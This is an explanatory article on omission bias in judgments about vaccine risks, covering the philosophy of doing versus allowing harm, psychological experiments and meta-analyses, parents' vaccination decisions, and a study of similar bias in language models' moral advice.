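# Deaths caused by intervening and deaths from not intervening: why they are judged differently

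## What is the difference between causing a death and not preventing one?

A vaccine, a drug or a safety rule can prevent many deaths and still cause a few. People, courts and government agencies often hold a decision-maker more responsible for the few deaths that such a measure causes than for the many that would have occurred without it. Psychologists have studied this difference for decades, and philosophers disagree about whether anything justifies it. It also bears on how regulators approve medicines, how doctors investigate deaths after vaccination and how states compensate families.

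In a hypothetical country, a disease will kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine fully prevents the disease but kills 5 of every 10,000 children who receive it. Vaccinating 10,000 children would reduce the deaths from ten to five, but those five children would die from a vaccine the health ministry gave them. The example adapts a hypothetical flu vaccine from a 1990 experiment described in *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994).

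Nearly all of the five children the vaccine kills would have lived without it. If the two risks are independent, so that the vaccine is no more dangerous to children whom the disease would have killed than to other children, the chance that a given vaccine victim would have died of the disease anyway is only 1 in 1,000. The vaccine therefore saves about ten children and kills about five different ones.

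The vaccination programme is an intervention, a chosen measure that changes what would otherwise happen. The figures of ten and five are expected deaths, the number of people exposed multiplied by each person's probability of death. For a million children they become 1,000 and 500. Expected deaths are averages, so actual numbers vary. In about one in four groups of 10,000 vaccinated children, there would be fewer than three or more than seven vaccine deaths. The example treats ten and five as exact because the moral question does not depend on that variation.

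### Doing harm and allowing harm

Doing harm means causing it, while allowing harm means failing to prevent it when one could have. A ministry with no vaccine and no way to get one therefore does not allow the ten deaths in this sense.

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the philosopher Philippa Foot gave an influential description of allowing. In the main kind, "forbearing to prevent", someone could stop a sequence of events already under way but does not, as when a person who could stop a leaking tap lets the water run. She also described enabling, which means removing an obstacle that holds events back, as when someone pulls a plug and lets the water out.

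The disease in the example is a sequence of events already under way, so a ministry that declines the vaccine does not prevent ten deaths. A ministry that vaccinates starts new sequences, five of which end in a fatal reaction to the injection. Withdrawing a vaccine already in use is harder to classify. It resembles disconnecting life support, and philosophers disagree about whether removing a barrier to harm counts as doing harm, allowing it or something else.

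The distinction between acting and not acting does not always match the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Foot's counterexample is an actor who fails to turn up for a performance. Staying away is an omission, but the actor spoils the play rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* includes a case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett in which a potential benefactor telephones an attorney to cancel a direct debit, and a child starves for want of the money. The call is an action, yet on one reading the caller only allows the death. Philosophers dispute both cases, but a similar problem arises in practice when officials turn down a vaccine. They act by holding meetings and signing a letter, but the signature does not by itself show that they killed the children who later die of the disease.

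Whether someone intends a death is separate from whether they cause it or fail to prevent it. A person can deliberately let a child drown to inherit his fortune, and can also kill without intending anyone's death. In Foot's example, the driver of a runaway tram steers away from five workmen and onto a track where one man is working. The driver kills the man but wishes him no harm, and would not attack him if he managed to avoid the tram. Similarly, a nurse whose patient collapses after a vaccination tries to save the patient. Officials foresee the five deaths if they vaccinate and the ten if they do not, and they want none of them. Intention therefore cannot explain why anyone would judge the five deaths differently from the ten.

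Doing harm also doesn't require making it certain. Someone who puts small amounts of poison in a victim's meals kills the victim if the poison works, even if it had a 20% chance of failing. An omission, on the other hand, can make harm certain, as when the only person able to water a plant doesn't water it and it dies. In the vaccine example, a single dose has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing the child who receives it, while a programme of 10,000 doses has a better than 99% chance of killing at least one child. When a dose does kill, the vaccine has caused the death, however small the risk was beforehand. Not vaccinating carries a greater risk for any one child, at 1 in 1,000.

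The words "doing" and "allowing" also don't imply that conduct is right or wrong. Parents who do not feed their child allow a death and behave appallingly. Someone who kills in self-defence does harm and may be justified. If "doing harm" meant "harming wrongfully", the question of whether doing harm is worse than allowing it would be trivial. Theories disagree about where to draw the line between doing and allowing and how much it matters morally, but the plain definitions are enough to describe the vaccine case.

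### Cause, responsibility, blame and choice

When a child dies after a vaccination, people want to know what caused the death, who is responsible, who deserves blame, and whether vaccinating was the better option. They often treat these as one question, but answering one does not settle the others.

Under a common test of causation, something causes a death if the death would not have happened without it. By this test, the vaccine caused the five vaccine deaths, but the failure to vaccinate also caused the ten disease deaths, since those children would almost certainly have lived if the ministry had vaccinated them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most widely accepted accounts of causation likewise count a failure to water houseplants as a cause of their death. One response is to separate a wide sense of "cause", which includes failures to prevent, from a narrow sense,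 which covers only doing. People who speak of deaths "caused by a vaccine" normally mean the narrow sense.

Timing alone does not establish a cause in either sense. Drug-safety officials therefore use the term "adverse event" for a harmful event that follows an intervention, whether or not the intervention caused it. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) reserves the term "adverse drug reaction" for cases where a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. For reporting purposes, however, an event that a doctor or patient reports spontaneously counts as a reaction even if the reporter says nothing about its cause. NCIRS, an Australian immunisation centre, says "adverse event" is defined broadly to encourage doctors, nurses and the public to report anything unusual after a vaccination.

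Suppose three of the 10,000 vaccinated children also die of unrelated illnesses in the weeks after the injection. The safety office then has eight fatal adverse events on file, five of which the vaccine caused. To work out which five, the office uses causality assessment, the procedure for deciding how likely it is that an intervention caused a particular adverse event.

"Responsibility" can mean having caused something, being legally liable for it, or having to answer for it morally. Baron and Ritov pointed out that subjects in an earlier study of euthanasia could have taken a question about "responsibility" to be about the law rather than about morality or advisability. In the moral sense, people are also responsible for what they allow. Parents have to answer for a child's illiteracy if they never arrange any schooling. Similarly, a ministry whose job is to protect children has to explain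 the ten deaths it could have prevented if it doesn't vaccinate, or the five deaths from the vaccine if it does. It may owe the families of those five an investigation and perhaps money, even if vaccinating was the right choice.

Blame also requires a fault, such as carelessness or a bad motive. If a nurse correctly gives a vaccine from a sound vial and the patient dies from it, the nurse has caused a death but deserves no blame. An official who leaves a vaccine order in a drawer for a year out of laziness deserves considerable blame, despite not killing anyone in the narrow sense.

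The philosopher Warren Quinn distinguished how hard an act is to justify from how much blame it deserves when it is unjustified. Police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. On Quinn's account, blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily other considerations can override the victim's right. So even if causing a death requires a stronger justification than allowing one, an unjustified killing need not deserve more blame than an unjustified failure to rescue.

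The question of choice is which option was better as things stood when somebody had to decide. By count alone, five deaths are better than ten, but the count does not settle whether a caused death should weigh more than an allowed one, or how much more (the "harm weight"). It is still consistent to say that the vaccine caused five deaths, the ministry is responsible for the programme, nobody deserves blame, and vaccinating was the better option.

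Arguments about real policies often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Baron and Ritov recall a debate from the early 1970s about seeding hurricanes (treating storm clouds to weaken the storm). Some argued against seeding even if it would reduce the total harm, because a seeded hurricane would hurt different people and the decision-makers would be responsible for that harm. This argument infers which option to take from who would be responsible for the damage, and that step needs a reason.

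A similar mistake can make a harm seem easier to excuse than it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, classifying civilian deaths in war as unintended side effects does not show that the attack was permissible or that the attackers bear no moral responsibility. The same applies to calling the harm to the five children a side effect.

### Why public health meets the problem so often

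Most medical treatment goes to people who are ill. If a patient dies after a risky operation for a burst appendix, the illness was already threatening their life. Preventive measures go mostly to people who are well. Of the 10,000 children in the example, 9,990 would have survived without the vaccine, and almost all of the five it kills come from that group.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2013) links this feature of vaccines to a demand for a high level of safety. Tolerance of risk is usually low because vaccines usually go to healthy people, often very young ones, and some countries make vaccination compulsory. AusVaxSafety, one of Australia's national systems for monitoring vaccine safety, gives much the same explanation. Other risk regulation can have the same structure, binding a whole population to protect a small fraction of it.

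The harms are also rare, which makes them hard to find in advance. If a trial gave the example's vaccine to 1,000 children, there would be roughly a 60% chance that none would die from it. The deaths might come to light only after the ministry had vaccinated tens of thousands. A typical new vaccine can reach nearly 90% of an age group in a fairly short time, according to the European guideline, and some of those children will inevitably fall seriously ill soon after the injection for unrelated reasons, which can make it hard to tell whether the vaccine was responsible. Such high coverage also leaves few similar unvaccinated children for comparison.

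Rarity and scale affect which deaths people can see. A death is identified if we know who died, and statistical if we know of it only from a change in a rate. Before the programme begins, all the deaths in the example are statistical. Afterwards, a child who dies within hours of an injection has a name and grieving parents, while the ten children the vaccine saved never find out that it saved them. But deaths from not intervening can be identified too. If the ministry had declined the vaccine, the ten children who died would also have had names. Some caused deaths, meanwhile, stay statistical. Foot remarked that people think it all right to raise a country's level of education even though statistics predict a rise in the suicide rate, and nobody could say which suicides the policy had caused.

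As vaccination reduces a disease, adverse events become more prominent and the person vaccinated may see no immediate benefit, according to an older guideline from the European Medicines Agency. The actual balance of risks can change too. If a vaccine killed 5 in 10,000 children, and vaccination reduced infection until an unvaccinated child's risk of dying from the disease fell from 10 to 4 in 10,000, the next child would be safer without the vaccine. But stopping the programme might let the disease return and raise the risk to 10 in 10,000 again.

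## How strongly do people judge caused deaths as worse?

Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful action worse than an equally harmful, or even more harmful, failure to act. Despite the name, researchers disagree about whether it is a mistake. Most studies either ask people to judge a character who has done harm or let it happen, or ask them to make a choice, such as whether to vaccinate a child. The effect appears fairly reliably in judgments but is weaker in choices, where psychologists dispute how many people it affects.

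### Judging people who act and people who stand by

Much of the later research builds on the experiments in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991). In the first, 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania read about John, a club tennis player who has to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, which Lendl is allergic to. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while Lendl orders it. In every ending, John hopes that a stomach ache will keep Lendl awake. The students rated John's morality from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100 (as immoral as possible in the situation).

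Of the 57 students, 37 rated John's silence as less bad than recommending the dressing, and only one rated an omission as worse. In a second story, about a witness who lets an innocent driver take the blame for a car accident, 39 students thought it less bad to say nothing to the police than to lie to them, and none thought the reverse. Among students who drew a distinction, the gap averaged about 28 points and ranged from 1 to 70. Asked what John should pay if Lendl sued, 34 students set a higher sum for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet, and 14 set the same sum for both.

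Someone who speaks up may seem keener to do harm than someone who stays silent, so Spranca and colleagues changed the story for a second group of 36 subjects to make John's intention the same in both endings. In the ending where he stays silent, John was now about to recommend the dressing when Lendl ordered it unprompted. Of the 33 subjects who agreed that John's intention was the same, 10 judged the recommendation worse and none judged the silence worse. The share who judged the recommendation worse had fallen from about two-thirds to under one-third, although the researchers had also made other changes, such as no longer telling subjects how the evening ended.

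The tennis story differs from a vaccination programme because John wants Lendl to fall ill. The same 36 people also read a story without malice, in which a mechanic sees a runaway train heading for one group of workmen and can switch it towards another. Of the 32 who gave usable answers, 21 thought it worse to switch the train from two men to three than to leave it heading for three, and nobody thought the opposite. Opinion was split on switching it from three men to two, which puts the mechanic in much the same position as a ministry that vaccinates. Ten people rated this better than leaving a train heading for two, and nine rated it worse.

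In all these experiments, each person saw the different endings side by side, which may have prompted them to look for a difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans recruited online, showing each person only one ending of each story. The researchers had registered their predictions and sample size in advance. People who read about a harmful action again rated it as more immoral than other people rated the matching omission, and they also awarded the victim more compensation.

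The gap in immorality ratings was 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings usually spread around their average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.45 means that about 62% of the time, a random reader of the action version would give a harsher rating than a random reader of the omission version. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The effect is moderate, and the two sets of ratings overlap a great deal.

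Showing each person only one ending also has a drawback, because some of the gap may then reflect suspicion about motives, which the second tennis experiment had largely removed. Participants thought that the characters who acted intended the harm more than those who stayed silent did, especially in the witness story. They also expected the characters who stayed silent to feel slightly more regret, the reverse of what older research on regret had found.

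Tahamata and Tseng (2025) found the same leniency towards omissions in moral stories that other researchers had written to study harmful intentions and outcomes. Studies using those stories had never reported whether the harm came from an action or an omission, so omission bias may have influenced some published findings about intention.

### The average effect across studies

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 measurements from 21 samples in 13 articles. The average effect was g = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. g is the same kind of measure as the gap in the tennis replication, with a small correction for small samples. On the bell-curve reading, the harmful action would get the harsher judgment about 62% of the time, with an interval from about 54%, which is close to chance, to about 71%.

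The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Some tests, but not all, suggested publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour studies with positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for it. There were also signs that the size of the effect depended on whether people judged for themselves or for others, what kind of outcome was at stake, whether the character had a special responsibility and how the study was designed. The 21 samples were too few to be sure about any of these.

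The estimate also depends on the statistical method. Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an earlier analysis that also covered 21 samples from 13 articles, put the average at 0.80 with one model and 0.74 with another. It therefore seems safe to say that people on average judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, but not to rely on an exact figure for the difference.

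Researchers could not work out from g, even if they knew it exactly, how many prevented deaths it takes to justify one caused death. Because g measures the gap in ratings relative to their spread, it would be large if everybody rated the action just slightly worse and agreed closely about it. A value of 0.45 also does not mean that a caused death counts 45% more. Many of the studies are about harms other than death, such as the tennis player's stomach ache and the innocent driver's fine. To estimate a harm weight, researchers have to ask people how much risk from an intervention they would accept to remove a larger risk.

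### How much vaccine risk people will accept

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, studied this question using the hypothetical flu vaccine on which the ministry example is based. Subjects imagined that their own child faced the same 10 in 10,000 risk of dying from the disease, and gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate. Someone who wanted only to keep the child alive would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000.

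In Baron and Ritov's later summary, most subjects answered well below 9 in 10,000. Those who showed this reluctance answered about 5 in 10,000 on average, half the risk from the disease. Some would not accept any risk from the vaccine.

An answer of 5 corresponds to a harm weight of 2, since the person requires the vaccine to prevent two deaths for each one it causes. An answer of 9 corresponds to a harm weight of about 1.1, and an answer of 1 to a harm weight of 10. For people who refuse any vaccine risk, no number of prevented deaths would be enough. People's answers can differ widely and still average 5, as answers of 1 and 9 do. The average also leaves out subjects who were not reluctant, so a harm weight of 2 describes, at most, the middle of the reluctant group and not a typical person.

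This kind of reluctance puts the child at greater risk. A parent who refuses a vaccine with a 6 in 10,000 risk of death leaves the child with a 10 in 10,000 risk, which is two-thirds higher, and the refusal benefits no other child.

Two variations changed the answers considerably. Reluctance fell sharply when the researchers said that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. This suggests that many subjects objected to the vaccine killing children who would have lived, even though a parent could not know whether their own child was one of them. Reluctance rose when subjects learned that only a vulnerable group of children could die from the vaccine, although no test could identify those children and the overall risk was the same. Parents can face the same problem with real vaccines when doctors suspect that some children are more susceptible but cannot tell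 which.

### Choosing a smaller risk of brain damage

Spranca and colleagues ran a different test, which could detect a preference for acting as well as one for doing nothing. Forty-eight people considered an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A treatment would prevent this but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. In a second version, the researchers swapped the percentages. Subjects rated treating and not treating from −100 to 100, taking in turn the roles of a doctor, a patient and a public health official deciding for many similar patients. Their average ratings were as follows.

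| Role | Do nothing (20% risk) | Treat (15% risk) | Do nothing (15% risk) | Treat (20% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | −38.0 | 53.4 | 62.9 | −51.5 |
| Patient | −34.9 | 48.8 | 60.5 | −51.9 |
| Public health official | −38.4 | 45.6 | 62.1 | −68.1 |

In every role, people on average preferred whichever option carried the smaller risk. But they rated doing nothing about 16 points higher than treating at the same level of risk. The gap was 23 points for the public health official and 11 for the doctor, though the difference between the roles could have been due to chance. The gap remained when people thought about many patients instead of one.

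Relatively few people think causing deaths is so much worse that they prefer a riskier option to avoid it. When treatment was the safer option, subjects rated doing nothing higher in 19 of 144 comparisons, or 13%. When doing nothing was safer, they rated treatment higher in only 3 of 144. A typical subject therefore rated a harmful treatment somewhat worse, but would still have chosen a treatment that reduced the overall risk.

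The roles made more difference in another study. According to Scientific American, Brian Zikmund-Fisher and his team asked people to decide about a vaccine or chemotherapy as a patient, a parent, a doctor or a medical director. People in the last three roles chose the vaccine more often than people deciding for themselves, and the chemotherapy scenario showed a similar trend. If that holds outside the laboratory, being responsible for somebody else can make people more willing to intervene. Having to answer for the result therefore doesn't necessarily make officials or doctors show more omission bias than patients.

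### Parents' actual decisions

In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) examined whether people's answers about imaginary vaccines are connected with what parents do. They posted questionnaires to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had printed articles both for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Of the 103 people who replied, 43 had not let their children have the vaccine or would not let them have it.

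These 43 parents were more likely than the others to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating, a belief that could lead a parent to refuse even without omission bias. But they were also more likely to show omission bias in test questions, even after the researchers adjusted for parents' beliefs about the dangers. If there were no real connection, a link that strong would turn up by chance in about 4 of every 1,000 such surveys.

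The survey shows a connection, but it is weaker evidence about how common the bias is. Readers of a magazine that was debating the vaccine are unlikely to be typical parents, and almost half of them did not reply. Some parents may also have refused the vaccine for other reasons and only afterwards come to think worse of harmful actions. Against this last possibility, Jiménez, Mesoudi and colleagues (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, note that answers about hypothetical vaccines have also predicted vaccination in research that followed people over time.

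A later study of parents, *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, found that those with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority, trusted medical providers less, and reacted more negatively to doctors' vaccine policies. The pattern held even among parents who considered vaccination a priority, so omission bias may appear as unease or distrust in parents who vaccinate anyway.

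### Do most people really prefer not to vaccinate?

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*, argued that earlier research had not shown any general reluctance to vaccinate. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults to make a simple choice about whether to vaccinate when the risks from the disease and the vaccine were balanced. A clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate.

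Because the total risk of death is the same with or without the vaccine, anyone who gives a caused death even slightly more weight than an allowed one should refuse it. If omission bias were widespread and strong enough to govern decisions, we would expect most participants to have refused.

Connolly and Reb attributed the earlier results partly to how researchers had collected them. People find it hard to name the exact vaccine risk at which they would change their minds, because they have to weigh probabilities against the seriousness of the outcomes. The range of possible answers can also distort the results. In the procedure Jiménez and colleagues describe, people considered vaccine risks from 0 to 10 in 10,000, with the disease risk fixed at 10 in 10,000. The unbiased answer is therefore at the top of the range, and anyone who is confused, careless or cautious will seem to have an omission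 bias. Someone who preferred the vaccine even when it was more dangerous than the disease could not say so.

In Connolly and Reb's account, their subjects' intentions depended less on a preference for action or inaction than on how much regret they expected to feel if things went badly. Fear of regret led some people to refuse the vaccine, but it led others to accept it, presumably because they imagined a child falling ill whom they could have protected. Few people mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices. Connolly and Reb concluded that there was no convincing evidence that omission bias played an important part in vaccination decisions. They added that even if researchers did find a general reluctance, nobody had yet shown that it would be a bias.

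Baron and Ritov replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004), reporting new experiments in which the effect appeared again with methods they considered appropriate. They also tested whether people simply prefer whatever is normal, which could look like omission bias when doing nothing is normal. They found a small preference for the normal option, but it could not explain the result. They accepted that people differ substantially and that some favour action, but thought omission bias would still be a concern even if only a substantial minority had it.

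The two sides' numbers conflict less than their conclusions do. Connolly and Reb have good evidence that most people will vaccinate when the choice is simple, and the 1990 experiment is a poor guide to how many would refuse. But even if most people favour vaccinating, a sizeable group could still count deaths from the vaccine more heavily than deaths from the disease. The brain-damage experiment suggests that such a group exists, because its design allowed errors in both directions and errors in favour of doing nothing were six times as common. The survey of parents also suggests this, though its sample was less representative.

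Omission bias can considerably increase the number of deaths even if only a minority of people have it. Suppose that a fifth of parents in the hypothetical country refuse the vaccine. Of every million children, 200,000 then go unvaccinated, and the disease kills about 200 of them. The vaccine would have killed about 100, so about 100 more children die than if all had been vaccinated, not counting deaths from any infections that unvaccinated children pass on. None of these studies can show whether a fifth is the right proportion for any real population.

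### Are vaccine side effects more memorable?

If people found side effects more serious than the same symptoms from a disease, or remembered them better, warnings about vaccines might spread more easily than warnings about infections. Jiménez and colleagues tested this with 202 British and American women. They aimed to recruit equal numbers with favourable and unfavourable attitudes to vaccination. Each woman imagined having a one-year-old who was ill, either from a vaccine or from a disease the vaccine would have prevented. She rated the severity of 24 symptoms, including vomiting, wheezing and bleeding, and then took a surprise memory test.

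The two groups did not differ in their severity ratings or memory, regardless of the women's attitudes to vaccination. This counts against one explanation of how fears about vaccines spread, but it does not show that people blame a parent equally for both illnesses. A parent can find vomiting equally unpleasant whatever caused it and still feel worse about having agreed to the injection.

Earlier evidence was mixed on whether people consider the same symptoms more serious when a vaccine causes them than when a disease does. Connolly and Reb found that 60% of their subjects considered symptoms from the two sources equally serious, while 8% considered the vaccine's side effects more serious. But they used vague descriptions such as "feeling horrible". Brown, Kroll and colleagues studied parents in Britain during the swine flu vaccination programme, when about half of parents planned to refuse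 the vaccine for their healthy young children (*Omission bias and vaccine rejection by parents of healthy children*, 2010). The parents sorted 13 specific symptoms into mild, moderate and severe. For nine of the 13, more parents chose a milder category when the symptom came from the disease than when it came from the vaccine.

### Punishing people who fail to prevent harm

Most of these studies ask for opinions, with no money at stake. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment, norms, and judged causality*, had people play a game for real money. Some players could press a red button to gain 40 units of game currency, which cost a victim 120. Others could then give up 40 units to press a green button that restored the victim's money. If nobody restored it, an unaffected bystander could propose fines for those who had pressed red,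 those who had failed to press green, or both. The victim had to approve the fines, and the victim and bystander shared the cost of imposing them.

Across four experiments with 580 people, players punished harmful actions more often and more heavily than harmful omissions. In one experiment, the harm required two actions and two omissions, so neither kind of behaviour was rarer than the other or cheaper to punish. In 28% of cases, bystanders proposed punishing only the people who had acted, in 5% only those who had failed to help, and in 33% both. The average proposed punishment was 4.17 units for an action and 1.17 for an omission.

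The preference for punishing actions persisted in another experiment, where harm required two actions but only one omission and punishing the omission would have been cheaper. Still, of the players who had the chance to fine both kinds of player and proposed any punishment, 78% proposed punishing an omission at least once. When Handfield and colleagues asked about fairness, 51% of players thought it fairer to punish the harmful action, 30% thought the two equally fair or unfair to punish, and 19% thought it fairer to punish the omission. The players were strangers losing small sums, so the exact proportions may not apply to deaths. But the experiment shows that people can punish actions more and still punish omissions quite often.

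### Language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, show a similar asymmetry when they give moral advice. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder that used 13 pairs of stories and found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people. The paper's own test has 218 pairs, and the second version in each pair reverses what will happen if nobody acts. In one pair, the first version has a friend who will put down an injured deer only if asked, and the second has a friend who will do so unless stopped. A model that answers "no" both times has recommended inaction twice, even though the deer lives in one case and dies in the other. Eight models did this in 6% to 55% of pairs, and five others did it in 6% to 25%. Within each of three families of models, the larger model did it less often.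 Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate among the first eight, but it recommended acting in both versions of 23% of pairs, so its advice was inconsistent too. The researchers had selected difficult dilemmas, on which the first eight models averaged 30%. On a random sample from the larger collection, the average was about 17%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut their average on the difficult dilemmas to 14%, partly because they recommended acting in both versions more often.

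## Why do people judge them as worse?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for omission bias. These explanations make different predictions, so experiments can help choose between them, but no single one fits all the results.

### The disease as a rival cause

When a child dies of a disease that a vaccine would have prevented, people can attribute the death to the disease, but when the vaccine kills a child, there is no other obvious cause. "Causal discounting" is the tendency to see someone as less of a cause of an outcome when another cause is obvious. If causal discounting explains omission bias, people judge a ministry that declines the vaccine leniently because they attribute the ten deaths to the disease.

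People's own explanations fit this. In the story about the tennis player and the salad dressing, Spranca and colleagues also asked whether John did more to cause Lendl's stomach ache by recommending the dressing than by keeping quiet. Of the 26 people who had judged the recommendation worse and answered clearly, 22 said that he did and that this justified their moral judgment. Of the 15 who had drawn no moral distinction, only five saw a difference in what John caused. When Jamison and colleagues reused the story, people who saw John as more of a cause also tended to judge him more immoral. But people may instead decide first that someone behaved badly and then describe him as more of a cause.

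In another of Spranca's experiments, 27 people read about an angry man whose neighbour's parked car rolls down a hill. In one ending he pushes the car. In the other two the car has faulty brakes, and he either removes a rock that would have stopped it or fails to put one in its way. Nine people thought it worse to push the car than to remove the rock, as causal discounting predicts. But 18 thought it worse to remove the rock than to fail to place one, even though the faulty brakes were a rival cause in both endings. Causal discounting therefore explains only part of the difference.

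Many people also cared whether the harm would have happened if the person had not been there. In another story, a soldier avoids a difficult mission by making sure a radio message doesn't get through. Fourteen of the 27 thought it worse for him to stand in front of the antenna and not move than to leave an antenna pointing the wrong way. He does nothing in either case, but in the first, the message would have arrived if he had not been there. Similarly, if the health ministry did not exist, the disease would still kill the ten children, but the vaccine would kill nobody. Baron and Ritov likewise concluded from their 2004 experiments that people mainly distinguish direct from indirect causation, rather than action from inaction.

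Spranca and colleagues think this is a poor basis for a decision. Someone who is present and knows about a danger can't choose to be absent or ignorant, so their decision should depend on whether a different choice would change the outcome. By that test, declining the vaccine matters as much to each of the ten children as giving it does to each of the five.

### Doing nothing as the normal choice

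According to norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller published in 1986, people react more strongly to an event when its cause is unusual. People usually find it easier to imagine not having done something they did than having done something they didn't. They therefore treat doing nothing as normal and compare actions with it. If so, bad results should feel worse, and good results better, when they follow an action.

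A simpler explanation is that people pay more attention to actions and so give their results more weight. Baron and Ritov called this "unequal weighting". In this account, people compare a result with how things stood before the decision, so a gain should feel better, and a loss worse, when it comes from acting than when it comes from not acting.

Baron and Ritov tested the two explanations in 1994 with 62 students at Ben-Gurion University. In one story, two investors each earn 6,000 shekels from their shares. One considered switching to another company but didn't, while the other switched. Both learn that the opposite choice would have earned 10,000. The students said which investor would feel better. In other versions, the investors ended up with the better of the two results, or both options lost money.

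| Result for both investors | The one who stayed feels better | The one who switched feels better | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller of two gains | 42 | 19 | 1 |
| The larger of two losses | 42 | 18 | 2 |
| The larger of two gains | 24 | 36 | 2 |
| The smaller of two losses | 24 | 34 | 4 |

After the worse result, 68% of students thought the investor who had done nothing would feel better, whether the result was a gain or a loss. Unequal weighting predicts the opposite for the gain, because if people gave extra weight to what an action brings, 6,000 shekels earned by switching should feel better than 6,000 earned by staying. Norm theory fits because the students seem to have compared the result with what the other choice would have brought. After the better result, a majority thought the investor who had switched would feel better, as norm theory also predicts, but that majority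 could be due to chance. The change in the students' answers between the worse and better results is unlikely to be due to chance.

Baron and Ritov found much the same when 63 people considered pension funds and trade policies. People preferred inaction more strongly when it led to the worse result, but no more strongly for losses than for gains.

An experiment with the hypothetical flu vaccine seemed to support unequal weighting, but a follow-up did not. Baron and Ritov varied the current death rate from the flu but kept next year's predicted rate for unvaccinated children at 10 in 10,000. People were more willing to vaccinate when the current rate was higher, although it didn't affect their child's risk. The researchers then asked 29 other people to explain their answers. Sixteen showed the same pattern, and none of them said that the results of acting mattered more. Six of the 16 said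 they had used the current rate to judge next year's danger, so they had apparently not accepted the prediction in the question.

Norm theory is a better explanation than unequal weighting, and it can explain why a parent would feel terrible after a vaccine death. But it does not by itself explain why anyone would refuse a vaccine that halves the risk of death. If not vaccinating is the standard of comparison, that vaccine should look like an improvement.

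What counts as normal is also unclear. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, point out that Kahneman and Miller did not explain why inaction should be the norm. After an earlier loss, people expect action, and the usual pattern of regret weakens or even reverses. If vaccination is routine, refusing it may be the unusual choice, and norm theory would then predict more regret after a death from the disease. But normality is probably not the whole explanation, since Baron and Ritov found only a small preference for whatever was normal in their later experiments.

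### Exchanging one kind of death for another

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. It could explain why people refuse a vaccine that prevents more deaths than it causes, if they count deaths from the disease and deaths from the vaccine separately. Vaccinating 10,000 children prevents ten disease deaths, a gain, and causes five vaccine deaths, a loss. Someone who gives losses 2.5 times as much weight as gains would count the five deaths as 12.5, more than the ten prevented, and refuse the vaccine. Someone who compared total deaths would see that vaccination lowers them from ten to five.

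This explanation predicts that people will be more willing to vaccinate when they have no reason to keep separate counts. That may be why reluctance fell so sharply when researchers said that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. Baron and Ritov also found that people were more willing to vaccinate when told that the vaccine killed nobody but sometimes failed to prevent the flu, even though the death rates among vaccinated children were the same as before.

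These results don't prove that loss aversion is the reason. If the vaccine kills only children who would have died anyway, or if it merely fails and the disease causes every death, then it kills no child who would otherwise have lived. People who object to killing such a child would therefore give the same answers even if they weighed gains and losses equally.

Loss aversion is also a poor explanation for the most reluctant people. In the 1994 flu experiment, eight of 41 people said they would probably not vaccinate even when the vaccine's risk was 1 in 10,000 and the disease's was 10 in 10,000. For loss aversion to explain this, they would have to give a vaccine death more than ten times the weight of a disease death. Some may have doubted the figures. But some people in the 1990 experiment refused to accept any vaccine risk, and loss aversion can explain that only if they gave the prevented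 deaths no weight.

Norm theory and loss aversion both assume that people use inaction as their point of comparison, but the evidence for this is mixed. If people do use it this way, they should often rate inaction as zero, neither good nor bad. In Spranca's brain-damage experiment, people rated doing nothing as zero 18 times and treatment as zero seven times. Baron and Ritov looked for the same tendency in two later experiments and found almost none.

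### A useful rule applied too widely

Another possibility is that people who refuse any vaccine risk are following a rule instead of weighing one risk against another. A rule such as "don't do anything that causes harm" would forbid a vaccine that kills even one child, however many it saves. Baron and Ritov thought such a rule could explain most of their results. That rule could not explain why people in some experiments also rated inaction higher when it led to the better outcome.

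Spranca and colleagues suggested that people learn such rules because they usually work. Someone who causes harm by acting often intends it and usually has to make some effort, while someone who lets it happen may not have noticed the danger. It is therefore reasonable to judge actions more harshly when nobody knows what a person was thinking. They thought it was a mistake to keep doing so when the intentions are known to be the same. They compared this to a student who learns that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height and then applies the same formula to a trapezoid.

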